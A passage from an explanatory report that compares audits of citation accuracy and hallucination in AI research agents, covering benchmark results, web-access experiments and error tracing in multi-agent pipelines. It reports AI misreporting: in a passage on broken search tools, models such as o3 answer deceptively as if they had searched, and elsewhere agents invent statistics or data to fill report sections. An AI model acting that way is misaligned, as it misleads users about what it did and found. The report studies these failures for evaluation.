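|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The two GPT models overstated least and Gemini most on all four question sets in the study. But a check with human annotators suggests that the figures in the middle column are too high. Of the claims that the judge scored 3 or above, an annotator gave only 62% a score that high. If that rate held for every system, confirmed overstatements would make up about 37% of Sonnet 5's conclusions, plus any the judge missed. The two annotators didn't fully agree with each other either, which is unsurprising because whether a conclusion is slightly too strong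 is a subjective judgment.

A claim can pass an ordinary citation check and still fail this one. For example, a report might say "the treatment works" and cite three studies that support it, when two others in its reference list found no effect. The cited studies support the claim, but it overstates the evidence as a whole.

Most citation scores also leave out source quality. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, found no benchmark that traced a claim to its citation and the passage in the source, and also checked the source's reliability. *CompareDR* partly addresses this gap with an evidence score from 0 to 100 that covers both source quality and support. In its test of nine systems on 40 tasks, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Meituan's LongCat 84, Kimi K3 77, Claude Opus 5 70, Gemini 3.7 Flash 46 and Qwen 3.8 Max 40. These are averaged ratings,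 partly relative to the other reports, so a score of 86 doesn't mean that 14% of the claims were wrong.

The ranking on evidence is also uncertain. When people compared 80 pairs of reports, the automatic evaluator's judgments on evidence matched theirs in only 47 cases, the lowest agreement for any of the five qualities tested. And several of the researchers work at Meituan, whose own agent came second.

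Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), published two months earlier, gives different results for citation quality. Claude's research agent led with 67, followed by LongCat with 65, ChatGPT with 64 and Gemini with 33. Product updates may partly explain the change in order. Gemini did badly in both comparisons and in the study of overstated conclusions. The model matters here, because Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's lighter, faster line.

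Recent models also had a high error rate on one narrow task. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and five other OpenAI and Anthropic models whether anyone had already studied a given research question. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which Zyskind kept out of the search results. On these questions, the models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question completely or almost completely, and 34 of those claims were wrong. But because the questions were new, few earlier papers came close to answering them. On questions that differed from a published paper in just one respect, most such claims were right. The error rate for a general literature review would probably fall between the two.

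### Why the audits disagree

Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 90% on DeepResearch Bench, 76% when *A Tale of Two Graphs* rescored the same reports with another judge, 58% in DeepTRACE and 5% on FINDER. The product surely changed over that time, but probably not enough to explain differences this large.

The OPPO team attributes FINDER's lower scores to its harder prompts. Difficulty clearly matters, since GPT-5 made more than three times as many citation errors in LiveResearchBench's market analyses as in its wide searches. But difficulty doesn't easily explain a score of 5%. Perplexity's FINDER reports contained an average of 29 supported citations each, and if those were 5% of the total, a typical report would have had about 560 citations. It seems more likely that a few reports had many supported citations and most scored close to zero, perhaps because the cited pages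 failed to load or the software couldn't match the links to the statements.

Failed page loads can also raise DeepTRACE's rate of unsupported statements. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the 15% of sources they couldn't read. If a statement's only support was in a paywalled newspaper article, DeepTRACE would presumably count the statement as unsupported.

An agent's ranking can depend on whether a benchmark penalizes uncited statements. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the best citation accuracy on FINDER, but on LiveResearchBench it came last of 17 systems for linking its claims to sources, scoring 31 out of 100. Both results can be correct, because FINDER checks the citations that are present, while Wang and colleagues deduct points in LiveResearchBench for missing ones. They found that o3 often left key facts uncited. The top score in their test, 81, went to Deerflow+, an agent they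 had modified to cite more carefully.

Scores can also fall because Onweller and colleagues treat a citation as covering both its own sentence and the uncited sentences before it. If a citation covers four sentences and the cited page supports only the last, the score is 25%, rather than the 100% it would be if the citation covered that sentence alone. This rule could explain a fair part of the gap between their results and the 80% or 90% in some other audits, but measuring how much would require rescoring the same reports under a narrower rule.

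They also judge support strictly, failing a fact if the page omits it or the judge is uncertain. The choice of threshold can greatly change the error rate. By Singha Roy and colleagues' scores, Claude Sonnet 5 overstated 60% of its conclusions if scores of 3 or higher count as overstatement, but 6% if only scores of 4 or higher count. In a separate experiment, Onweller and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's support rate fell sharply as it searched more.

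Some published percentages aren't error rates. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), only 18.4% of the citations support their claims, because the researchers chose hard cases to test eight model judges. The judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The differences between them were within the margin of error. FINDER's developers report that fabrication made up 19% of failures, the largest share among their 14 categories. This is a share of the problems they catalogued across whole reports, and it can't be converted into a share of claims.

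### The missing human comparison

None of these audits gives an error rate for people who wrote reports on the same questions. A failure rate of 50% is bad for someone relying on a particular citation, but without a human error rate to compare it with, it doesn't show that an agent is less careful than a hurried analyst.

The nearest comparison with human writers comes from a simpler task, summarizing scientific texts. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who tested ten language models on about 4,900 summaries. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalize beyond the source. Those models are now old, and summarizing one text doesn't involve searching the web or choosing which of 50 pages to cite. Specialists in the DeepFact study missed many planted errors, but they were checking reports, so their results don't show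 how many errors they would make when writing them.

A fair test would give people the same questions and web access, then score their reports with the same parser and judge. The human scores might be lower than expected, because people also write several sentences and put one citation at the end, which would lose them points under Onweller and colleagues' rule.

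## How access to web pages changes the rate of unsupported claims

Web access usually makes more of a model's statements true, especially when the facts are obscure. It improves citations less, because a model with search rarely invents a source but still often cites a real page for something the page doesn't contain. In one experiment, this problem got much worse as the agent was allowed to search more.

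### The same model with and without the web

The most informative tests compare one model's answers to the same questions with and without web access. OpenAI ran such a test for the system card (safety report) that accompanied GPT-5 in August 2025. It used two public collections of prompts: LongFact, which contains questions requiring detailed answers about concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore, which contains requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer, looked them up online and marked them true, false or unsure.

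The resulting error rates appear in two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Each cell below gives the rate without browsing, then with it.

| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
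| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

On biographies, browsing cut the error rates of both GPT-5 Thinking and o3 by about three-quarters, a drop of 2.7 percentage points for GPT-5 Thinking and 18.5 for o3. On concepts, the models made few errors even without browsing, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it.

The rates near 1% are not precise, since the grader's false alarms alone could account for them.

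These tests measure whether claims are true, whereas *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks their citations. The researchers asked models difficult questions about law, research papers and medical guidelines, told them to cite a source for every factual claim, and had another model ask two follow-up questions. A model judge then fetched the full text of the sources, including PDFs. A claim failed if the source didn't exist as described or didn't contain the claim. In a fourth domain, coding, a response failed if it used a software package or function that doesn't exist.

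| Domain | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search cut the average failure rate by 29% for GPT-5.2 and by half for Opus 4.5. The rates without search are so high partly because the models had to cite sources from memory. A chatbot that answers from memory and cites nothing would be a more natural baseline, but this test can't score one.

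GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases, as did Opus 4.5 on coding. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The legal results come from at most 1,500 claims per configuration, so a two-point gap isn't unusual even if search has no effect. GPT-5.2's legal score also changed by more than that when Fan and colleagues varied how long it reasoned before answering. The model failed on 28.8% of claims at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

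Still, search clearly helped GPT-5.2 less in law than in medicine or research. Fan and colleagues don't explain why. One plausible reason, which I can't verify, is that the model's legal knowledge was already fairly good, since its failure rate without search was less than half as high in law as in medicine or research.

The two kinds of test also give very different rates for the same model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the error rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing below 1% in each of five subject areas, including "legal and regulatory". Fan and colleagues found that 35.6% of its legal claims failed. OpenAI used prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and checked whether each claim was true. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and failed even a true claim if its citation didn't support it. Both results can be right, but a reader who checks citations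 will find results closer to Fan and colleagues'.

The rate also depends on what is counted. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats figures from Mashable showing that browsing lowered the same model's rate from 10.9% to 5.8%. Those numbers are probably the share of responses with at least one major error, which OpenAI also tracks, and a long response has many chances to contain one.

Comparisons of this kind are harder to find for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, but doesn't compare results with and without search. Anthropic ran the factual tests for Claude Mythos Preview without search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* reports that hallucinations fell 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it, but these figures compare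 the new model with earlier ones, so they don't measure how much web access helped.

### Why search helps most with obscure facts

Models tend to retain facts that appeared often in their training data. Fan and colleagues tested models on rarer facts by asking short questions about obscure but real things, such as artworks shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. They also asked about artworks and papers they had made up. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess.

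Search gives the model a page to read instead. This fits the OpenAI results, where browsing helped far more with biographies, which are full of dates and places, than with general concepts. The effect is larger still on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% of them correctly and 40% incorrectly without the web. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy for the same model with web search, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the questions have faulty answer keys.

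Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on one set of questions from memory and on another with a search tool. Scores ranged from 16% to 76% from memory and from 60% to 84% with search. GPT-5 mini scored 16% from memory and 68% with search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 31% and 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63% and 64%. Because the two sets had different questions, these gaps don't measure how much search helped any one model. But the narrower range with search suggests that models that score poorly from memory can make up much of the difference by looking things up.

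Even with search, though, models make more mistakes on unfamiliar facts than on familiar ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested three models with search on writing bibliographic records for scientific papers. GPT-5 wrote the records for 49 papers, nearly all of them popular, without searching, and got 85% of the details right. For recent papers, all three models searched more than 97% of the time, but accuracy was only 65%. Accuracy would presumably have been lower without search, but the study didn't test this. Perhaps a model that partly remembers a paper can more easily spot the right search result, or notice when a result is wrong.

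### The errors that reading brings

Fan and colleagues separated invented sources from real sources that don't contain the claim. These are the failure rates on research questions:

| Model | Source is wrong or doesn't exist | Source doesn't contain the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% with search | 73.8% → 51.6% with search |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% with search | 83.9% → 29.5% with search |

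Search reduced the first kind of failure by around 80% for both models. It reduced the second kind by 65% for Opus 4.5 but only 30% for GPT-5.2.

The difference between the models may come partly from the sources they chose. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, and Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages. The models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, so GPT-5.2 may often have cited papers it had seen only in part. The judge could open those PDFs and find that the claimed details weren't there. Claude's lower failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it read more carefully, and a specialist might have preferred GPT-5.2's sources.

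Even with the right documents, models misread some of them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gave models a large set of documents about a simulated world, so that they couldn't rely on memory. Six models answered 90% to 97% of simple questions correctly when the documents contained the fact, and made up an answer 2% to 18% of the time when they didn't.

Reading accurately and reporting that something is missing seem to be separate skills. DeepSeek-V3.1 was slightly better than GLM-4.6 at finding facts that were present (95% against 94%), but when a fact was absent, it made one up almost twice as often (17% against 10%).

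A model can also cite a real, relevant paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", which cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA even though that paper says the answers should not change over time. An agent can also merge two sources, as in the PwC sentence that combined an investment figure from a press release with a percentage from elsewhere. Without search, the model would not have had the press release. In the stronger systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, citation errors like these, made while assembling the report, had replaced hallucination as the main problem. An agent can also read a page accurately and repeat a falsehood from it.

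The model may also answer as if it had searched when the search failed. OpenAI tests this by giving a model questions that require browsing and making every browsing call return an error. In the GPT-5 system card, o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. GPT-5.2 Thinking did only slightly better, at 9.1%. On a similar test in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates in its text.

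A broken tool is probably easier for a model to handle than a search that misses the answer, because a broken tool returns an error message. If an agent looks for a ferry's passenger count and finds ten pages about the ferry, none with the count, it gets no error message to signal that the information is missing.

### The search-depth experiment

If reading introduces errors, an agent that reads more might make more of them. Onweller and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by varying their agent's limit on tool calls from 2 to 150. A tool call is a single action, such as running a search. They checked the citations as they had in their comparison of 14 models.

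The paper doesn't report how many citations each result is based on, but it gives three percentages for each setting, and only certain totals can produce all three. The table includes the smallest total that fits. The true total could be a multiple of it or another larger number that fits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports the claim | Smallest possible total | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the claim | Smallest possible total |
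|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

Meanwhile, at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every setting.

Onweller and colleagues summarize the result as an average drop of about 42%. That figure is in percentage points, and it doesn't describe either model well because their results differ so much. GPT-5.4 fell 62 points, losing 79% of its original score, while Opus 4.6 fell 22 points, losing 28%.

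The decline for GPT-5.4 is too large to be explained by small samples. Even if the first figure is 11 citations out of 14, its margin of error runs from roughly 52% to 92%, far above the 11% to 24% for the last figure. For Opus 4.6, the first and last figures alone (4 out of 5 and 11 out of 19) are compatible with no change.

The order of the scores is better evidence. Each model's seven scores fall steadily except for one small rise. If search depth made no difference and every ordering were about equally likely, a sequence this close to a steady decline would occur about once in 720 times. So the decline is probably real for both models, but its size for Opus 4.6 is quite uncertain.

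It's also unclear how the experiment fits with the paper's main comparison, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% and the leading models reportedly made 73 to 211 tool calls. If those figures are per question, GPT-5.4 should have scored below 40%, based on the table above. If they are totals for about 30 questions, the models made only 2 to 7 calls per question, and 47.7% roughly matches the table.

### Is it information overload?

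Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. On their account, a model with more retrieved text to combine is more likely to mix up facts or attach them to the wrong source. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't hold the claims fixed, and an agent that searches more also makes different claims.

Suppose an agent with two tool calls makes 10 simple claims, and its citations support 8 of them. With more searching, it makes the same 10 claims, 8 of them still supported, and adds 40 harder ones, of which 12 are supported. The share of its claims that are supported falls from 80% to 40%, although it hasn't got worse at anything and the reader now has 20 supported claims instead of 8.

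Something like this could explain GPT-5.4's steep fall between 2 and 10 calls. If the smallest totals are correct, its supported citations rose from 11 to 45 as its score dropped by 33 points. It explains the fall between 50 and 150 calls less easily, because total citations fell from 142 to 120 and supported citations from 54 to 20. Adding hard claims can't reduce the number of supported citations, so the agent must have replaced claims, cited them less accurately or finished fewer reports.

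Changes in citation placement could also affect the score. If a deeper search leads to longer paragraphs with one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues' rule for matching citations to sentences will tend to lower the score, even if the agent interprets its sources just as accurately.

To test the overload explanation directly, researchers could ask the agent for the same 20 facts each time and vary how many other pages it has to read. They could also compare the unsupported claims with everything the agent retrieved. Overload should mostly produce misattributions, because the agent would have retrieved the right page but cited another. If the extra errors were fabrications, it would be more likely that the agent was attempting claims it had no source for.

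Comparisons between products don't show a consistent relationship between the number of citations and accuracy. Onweller and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models cited more and were less accurate than Anthropic's, and Du and colleagues found that Gemini's research agent produced 111 supported citations per report but had lower citation accuracy than Perplexity's. But in DeepTRACE, GPT-5 deep research made almost 200 citations per answer and had the highest citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that the number of citations alone doesn't determine reliability.

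A single model can also cite more sources and be right more often. When Fan and colleagues raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from none to high on the legal questions, it cited 920 different sources instead of 647, and its failure rate fell from 46% to 26%. The model was working without search, so this result doesn't rule out overload from reading web pages.

Data from ordinary use would also be misleading because agents search more when a task is hard. In the study of bibliographic records, GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources for popular papers and about 65 for recent or rarely cited ones. *DeepStress* (2026), which deliberately worsened the documents agents received, found that GPT-based agents generally responded by searching more. Simply comparing long searches with short ones would therefore show more errors in the long ones, even if the extra searching had helped. Onweller and colleagues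 avoided most of this problem by setting the limit themselves.

*W&D* (2026) found that an agent answered more fixed questions correctly when it sent out several search queries at once instead of one at a time. One question was what share of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held in 2021, according to the United Nations. The agent with parallel queries found several figures and picked the one from an official UN report, while the one-at-a-time agent relied on an unofficial database and got the answer wrong.

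This doesn't contradict the search-depth experiment, because *W&D* scored a single final answer and Onweller and colleagues scored every citation in a report. An agent could well do better on one measure and worse on the other, for example by finding the right UN figure for its main conclusion while citing the wrong pages for much of the surrounding detail. Parallel searching also reduces the number of rounds, so it differs from letting an agent continue for longer.

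## Where errors enter between the search and the report

A sentence in a report can end up unsupported for several reasons. The search tool may have garbled a page, a researcher agent may have mixed up two pages, or the orchestrator, which writes the report, may have dropped a citation. Comparing the finished report with its sources can't show which of these happened, so two studies from 2026 also examined the agents' intermediate work. In the strongest open-source system they covered, most of the faulty sentences had an error introduced when the orchestrator wrote the report, and most of those errors involved citations.

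### Testing an agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues examine one agent at a time. They collect everything it received and everything it wrote, and assume that what it received was correct. The agent must then write sentences that its inputs support and carry over the citations that came with those inputs. This narrows the comparison, since an agent's inputs are much shorter than the hundreds of full pages behind a report.

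A model judge (GPT-5 mini) tests each sentence in order and stops at the first failure. There are four possible errors:

- Hallucination. The judge copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. Together, the passages don't fully support it.
- Reliance on uncited input. The passages support the sentence, but they no longer do once the judge removes those without a citation.
- Uncited output. The inputs had citations, but the sentence has none.
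- Insufficient citations. The sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs. The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and these don't support it.

A report by Nvidia's AI-Q cited a survey of how central banks manage their reserves for the claim that bonds held for liquidity had an average duration of around 10 months and those held for investment around 27 months. The judge's verdict was insufficient citations. The orchestrator had received a researcher's note with the same figures and a citation, so the sentence was neither a hallucination nor based on uncited input. But the note cited a different World Bank document, and once the judge set the note aside, nothing left in the inputs supported the figures. The figures may well be right, but a reader who follows the report's link won't find them.

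A claim can count as a hallucination in this sense without being fabricated, because the judge checks it only against what one agent received. Another agent in the same system may have retrieved a page that supports it. In one case, an orchestrator described a Japanese consumer study using details that were missing from its inputs, but some of those details appear in the cited paper. The paper may have been in the model's training data.

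### Tracing a sentence back to its origin

The same test can show where an error in the final report originated. Hirsch and colleagues first use the pages saved in the system's log to find the sentences that fail on citation recall. They then test each sentence at the orchestrator. If the orchestrator made a mistake, they attribute the error to it and stop. Otherwise they move back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continue until they find a mistake or reach a raw page.

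In one AI-Q run, the search tool summarized several pages about a new US Space Force office for operations between Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would feed tracking data into joint databases, which none of the pages mentioned. A researcher agent put this in a note with links to two real articles, and the orchestrator summarized the note accurately and kept the links. Both agents passed their own tests, so the error was attributed to the search tool.

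A researcher invented the Google Cloud procedure described earlier, and the orchestrator condensed it into a vague remark about scheduled limits. The remark was harder to recognize as false than the original.

### Which agents make the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. The mistake rates below cover most of the systems' agents, and each is based on a sample of 110 to 200 sentences or snippets.

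| System | Agent | Model | Works from | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Search tool, snippets | Outside service | One page | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Search tool, summaries | Outside service | Up to three pages | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | Many search results | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | Researchers' notes | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Page summarizer | GPT-5 nano | One page | 0.9% |
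| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | Many page summaries | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (drafts the report) | GPT-5 mini | Notes | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator (edits the draft) | GPT-5 | Draft and notes | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Page summarizer | gpt-oss-20b | One page | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | Many pages | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | Notes and page summaries | 92.5% |

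The agents that condense a single page do best. Part of their advantage comes from the scoring, because an agent with only one page can hardly cite the wrong page, and the snippets are copied text that the judge checks only for missing context. But citation errors explain only a small part of the gap, because hallucinations made up 79% of the AI-Q researcher's mistakes and about 56% of all its sampled sentences.

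Differences in model quality don't explain the rise in mistakes either. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano made one mistake in 110 sentences when summarizing single pages, while the larger GPT-5 mini made mistakes in almost half its sentences when combining them. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its mistake rate still rose from 15% to 50% to 93%.

The final reports had a citation recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors started at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. The remaining 0.4% works out to a single error by the search tool. This is quite possibly the Space Force error.

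The researcher has mistakes in 71% of its sentences but accounts for only 15% of the final errors, partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The tracing rule also lowers the researcher's share because it works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the rule attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator would therefore remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors, because some of those sentences also contain an earlier mistake.

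The kinds of error also differ between systems. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, and nearly the same share of the errors that started at its orchestrator. Almost all of the MS-Agent orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and its reports sometimes cited the ID of an internal note, which is useless to a reader. Ordinary software could probably replace many of those IDs with the web addresses stored in the notes. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often precise but invented statistics attached to real sources.

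Hirsch and colleagues think TrajectoryKit's smaller model is responsible. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same system with different models. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast, with the same limitation. Its judge found unsupported content in 25 of 100 reports by Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-5, and in 80 of 100 by Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. Step Deep Research often seemed to invent data to fill a section that the report's structure required. Open Deep Research strayed from the user's instructions more often, in 51 reports compared with 7.

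The mistake rates and tracing results from Hirsch and colleagues come from only 20 English-language tasks. They checked their method against human labels on 50 sentences, all from AI-Q, and it matched the annotators on 76% of them. With so few sentences, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Attributing an error to a researcher also requires two correct verdicts, that the orchestrator did not cause it and that the researcher did. If each were right 76% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be right only 58% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since some disagreements are about the kind of error and don't affect which agent it is attributed to. The gap in mistake rates between condensing one page and combining several is too large for judge error to explain easily, but a 10-point difference between two agents may not be real.

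### Why merging pages is harder

An agent that summarizes one page mostly has to select and rephrase. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which proposes a way to keep citations accurate in summaries of several documents, identifies three further difficulties with such summaries: the same fact appears in several documents, the documents disagree, and one sentence may need support from more than one of them.

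Suppose one page gives the Norvik ferry's passengers for 2024 and another gives its passenger journeys for 2023. An agent can summarize either page by copying the number, but if it combines them, it must account for the fact that a return trip counts as two journeys and perhaps only one passenger. Otherwise, it may report a fall in traffic that neither page supports. It must also track which page each number came from, and Onweller and colleagues suggest in their account of information overload that more pages mean more chances to mix them up.

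The problem is older than research agents. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now outdated, on summarizing sets of documents. On average, up to 75% of the content in a model's summaries was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more common toward the end of a summary.

Information can pass between agents with little loss. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models pass on a brief of 12 facts six times, each seeing only the previous model's message. A strong model preserved at least 97% of the facts in every message format, while a very small one preserved 61% to 82%. The models only had to restate the brief, without choosing or combining facts. This suggests that the number of handoffs matters less than the comparison with a game of telephone implies. With a capable model, most of the damage probably occurs when agents do more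 than restate the content, such as when they select or combine facts.

Accurate copying preserves errors too. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one partway through, the wrong name survived three more handoffs in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. That experiment used the small model, and nothing in the messages could have revealed the correct name. The agents that passed on the Space Force claim, however, could in principle have checked the original articles.

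### Two small fixes

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they replaced the researchers' notes with raw snippets from the pages those notes cited, and gave these to the orchestrator.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
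| Original AI-Q | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| With the instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |
| With raw snippets | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points, and precision rose by 3 points with the instruction and nearly 7 with the snippets. The figures after ± are standard errors, and they are large enough that the gains in recall could be due to chance. All three versions answered the same 50 questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be clearer, but the paper doesn't report one. The gain in precision from the snippets is the most convincing of the four gains. The changes take so little effort that a developer might reasonably try them anyway.

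The instruction also changed the mix of remaining errors. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds of citation error must have grown from about 22% to 47%. Some sentences that used to have no citation may now have an incomplete one. The researcher's share of final-report errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, perhaps partly because the orchestrator's mistakes had been hiding some of the researcher's.

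An experiment outside web research somewhat supports passing on raw material. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had a series of agents play small text games with hidden rules, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. The series learned less than a single agent that kept its full history. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could see the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Working out a game's rules is different from reporting what a page contains, though, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

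*Attributable by Construction* describes a system that ties each claim to an exact passage when it extracts the claim, then groups equivalent claims from different documents and keeps all their passages. The model that writes the summary may only produce sentences tagged with one of these groups. This should largely prevent uncited output, although the model could still misstate a claim in a correctly tagged sentence.

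### Checking the whole research process

Hirsch and colleagues needed complete logs, which commercial products don't provide. Zhan and colleagues instead worked from the partial records they had reconstructed from the products' web pages. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, breaks each run into individual claims and planned actions, and the question into separate requirements. It looks for four kinds of failure:

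- Grounding errors are the fabrications and misattributions defined earlier.
- Noise-induced errors occur when an agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it.
- Intent errors occur when it ignores one of the user's requirements or pursues something else.
- Propagation errors occur when it plans an action on the basis of an earlier hallucination.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Total | Requirements ignored | Actions based on a hallucination | Neglect score (0–1) |
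|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% | 0.2% | 0.39 |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.24 |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | not visible | not visible | 0.48 |
| Salesforce (open-source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.10 |

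Zhan and colleagues found that between 22% and 32% of claims were fabricated or misattributed, but these rates don't represent everyday use. They started with 322 questions from other benchmarks and kept the 75 on which two test agents had hallucinated most. They then added 25 questions that they had altered so that no answer existed. The percentages cover both interim findings and the final report, so they aren't comparable with citation recall.

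Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity have almost the same total but different mixes of errors. OpenAI's agent fabricated about twice as many claims as it misattributed, while Perplexity's misattributed somewhat more than it fabricated. Salesforce's total is the highest because of its misattributions, which better citation handling might fix without more searching.

The results on unanswerable questions show how hard it is to discourage fabrication without also discouraging answers. Gemini didn't recognize any of the 25. Salesforce recognized 80% and Qwen 72%, but neither answered any of the 25 comparable answerable questions correctly. An agent that nearly always gives up will score very well on unanswerable questions.

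The automated checker was right 95% of the time on a standard set of claims about Wikipedia and 87% of the time on scientific claims. Two annotators reviewed 20 research runs and used their findings to improve the checker over three rounds. After that, about 4% of the items had discrepancies. The 4% figure is probably optimistic, because they seem to have refined and tested the checker on the same 20 runs.

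### Do early errors cause later ones?

Zhan and colleagues linked hallucinations into chains when a later one seemed to follow from an earlier one. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the hallucinations that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues call this a domino effect and recommend correcting errors early.

The timing is weak evidence for that, because chance alone would produce nearly the same result. The first error in a chain is by definition the earliest, and if two errors occur at random times, the earlier one falls in the first third 56% of the time. The links are also uncertain, because the method joins two claims if the first logically implies the second, and that would also be true if the agent had misread the same page twice.

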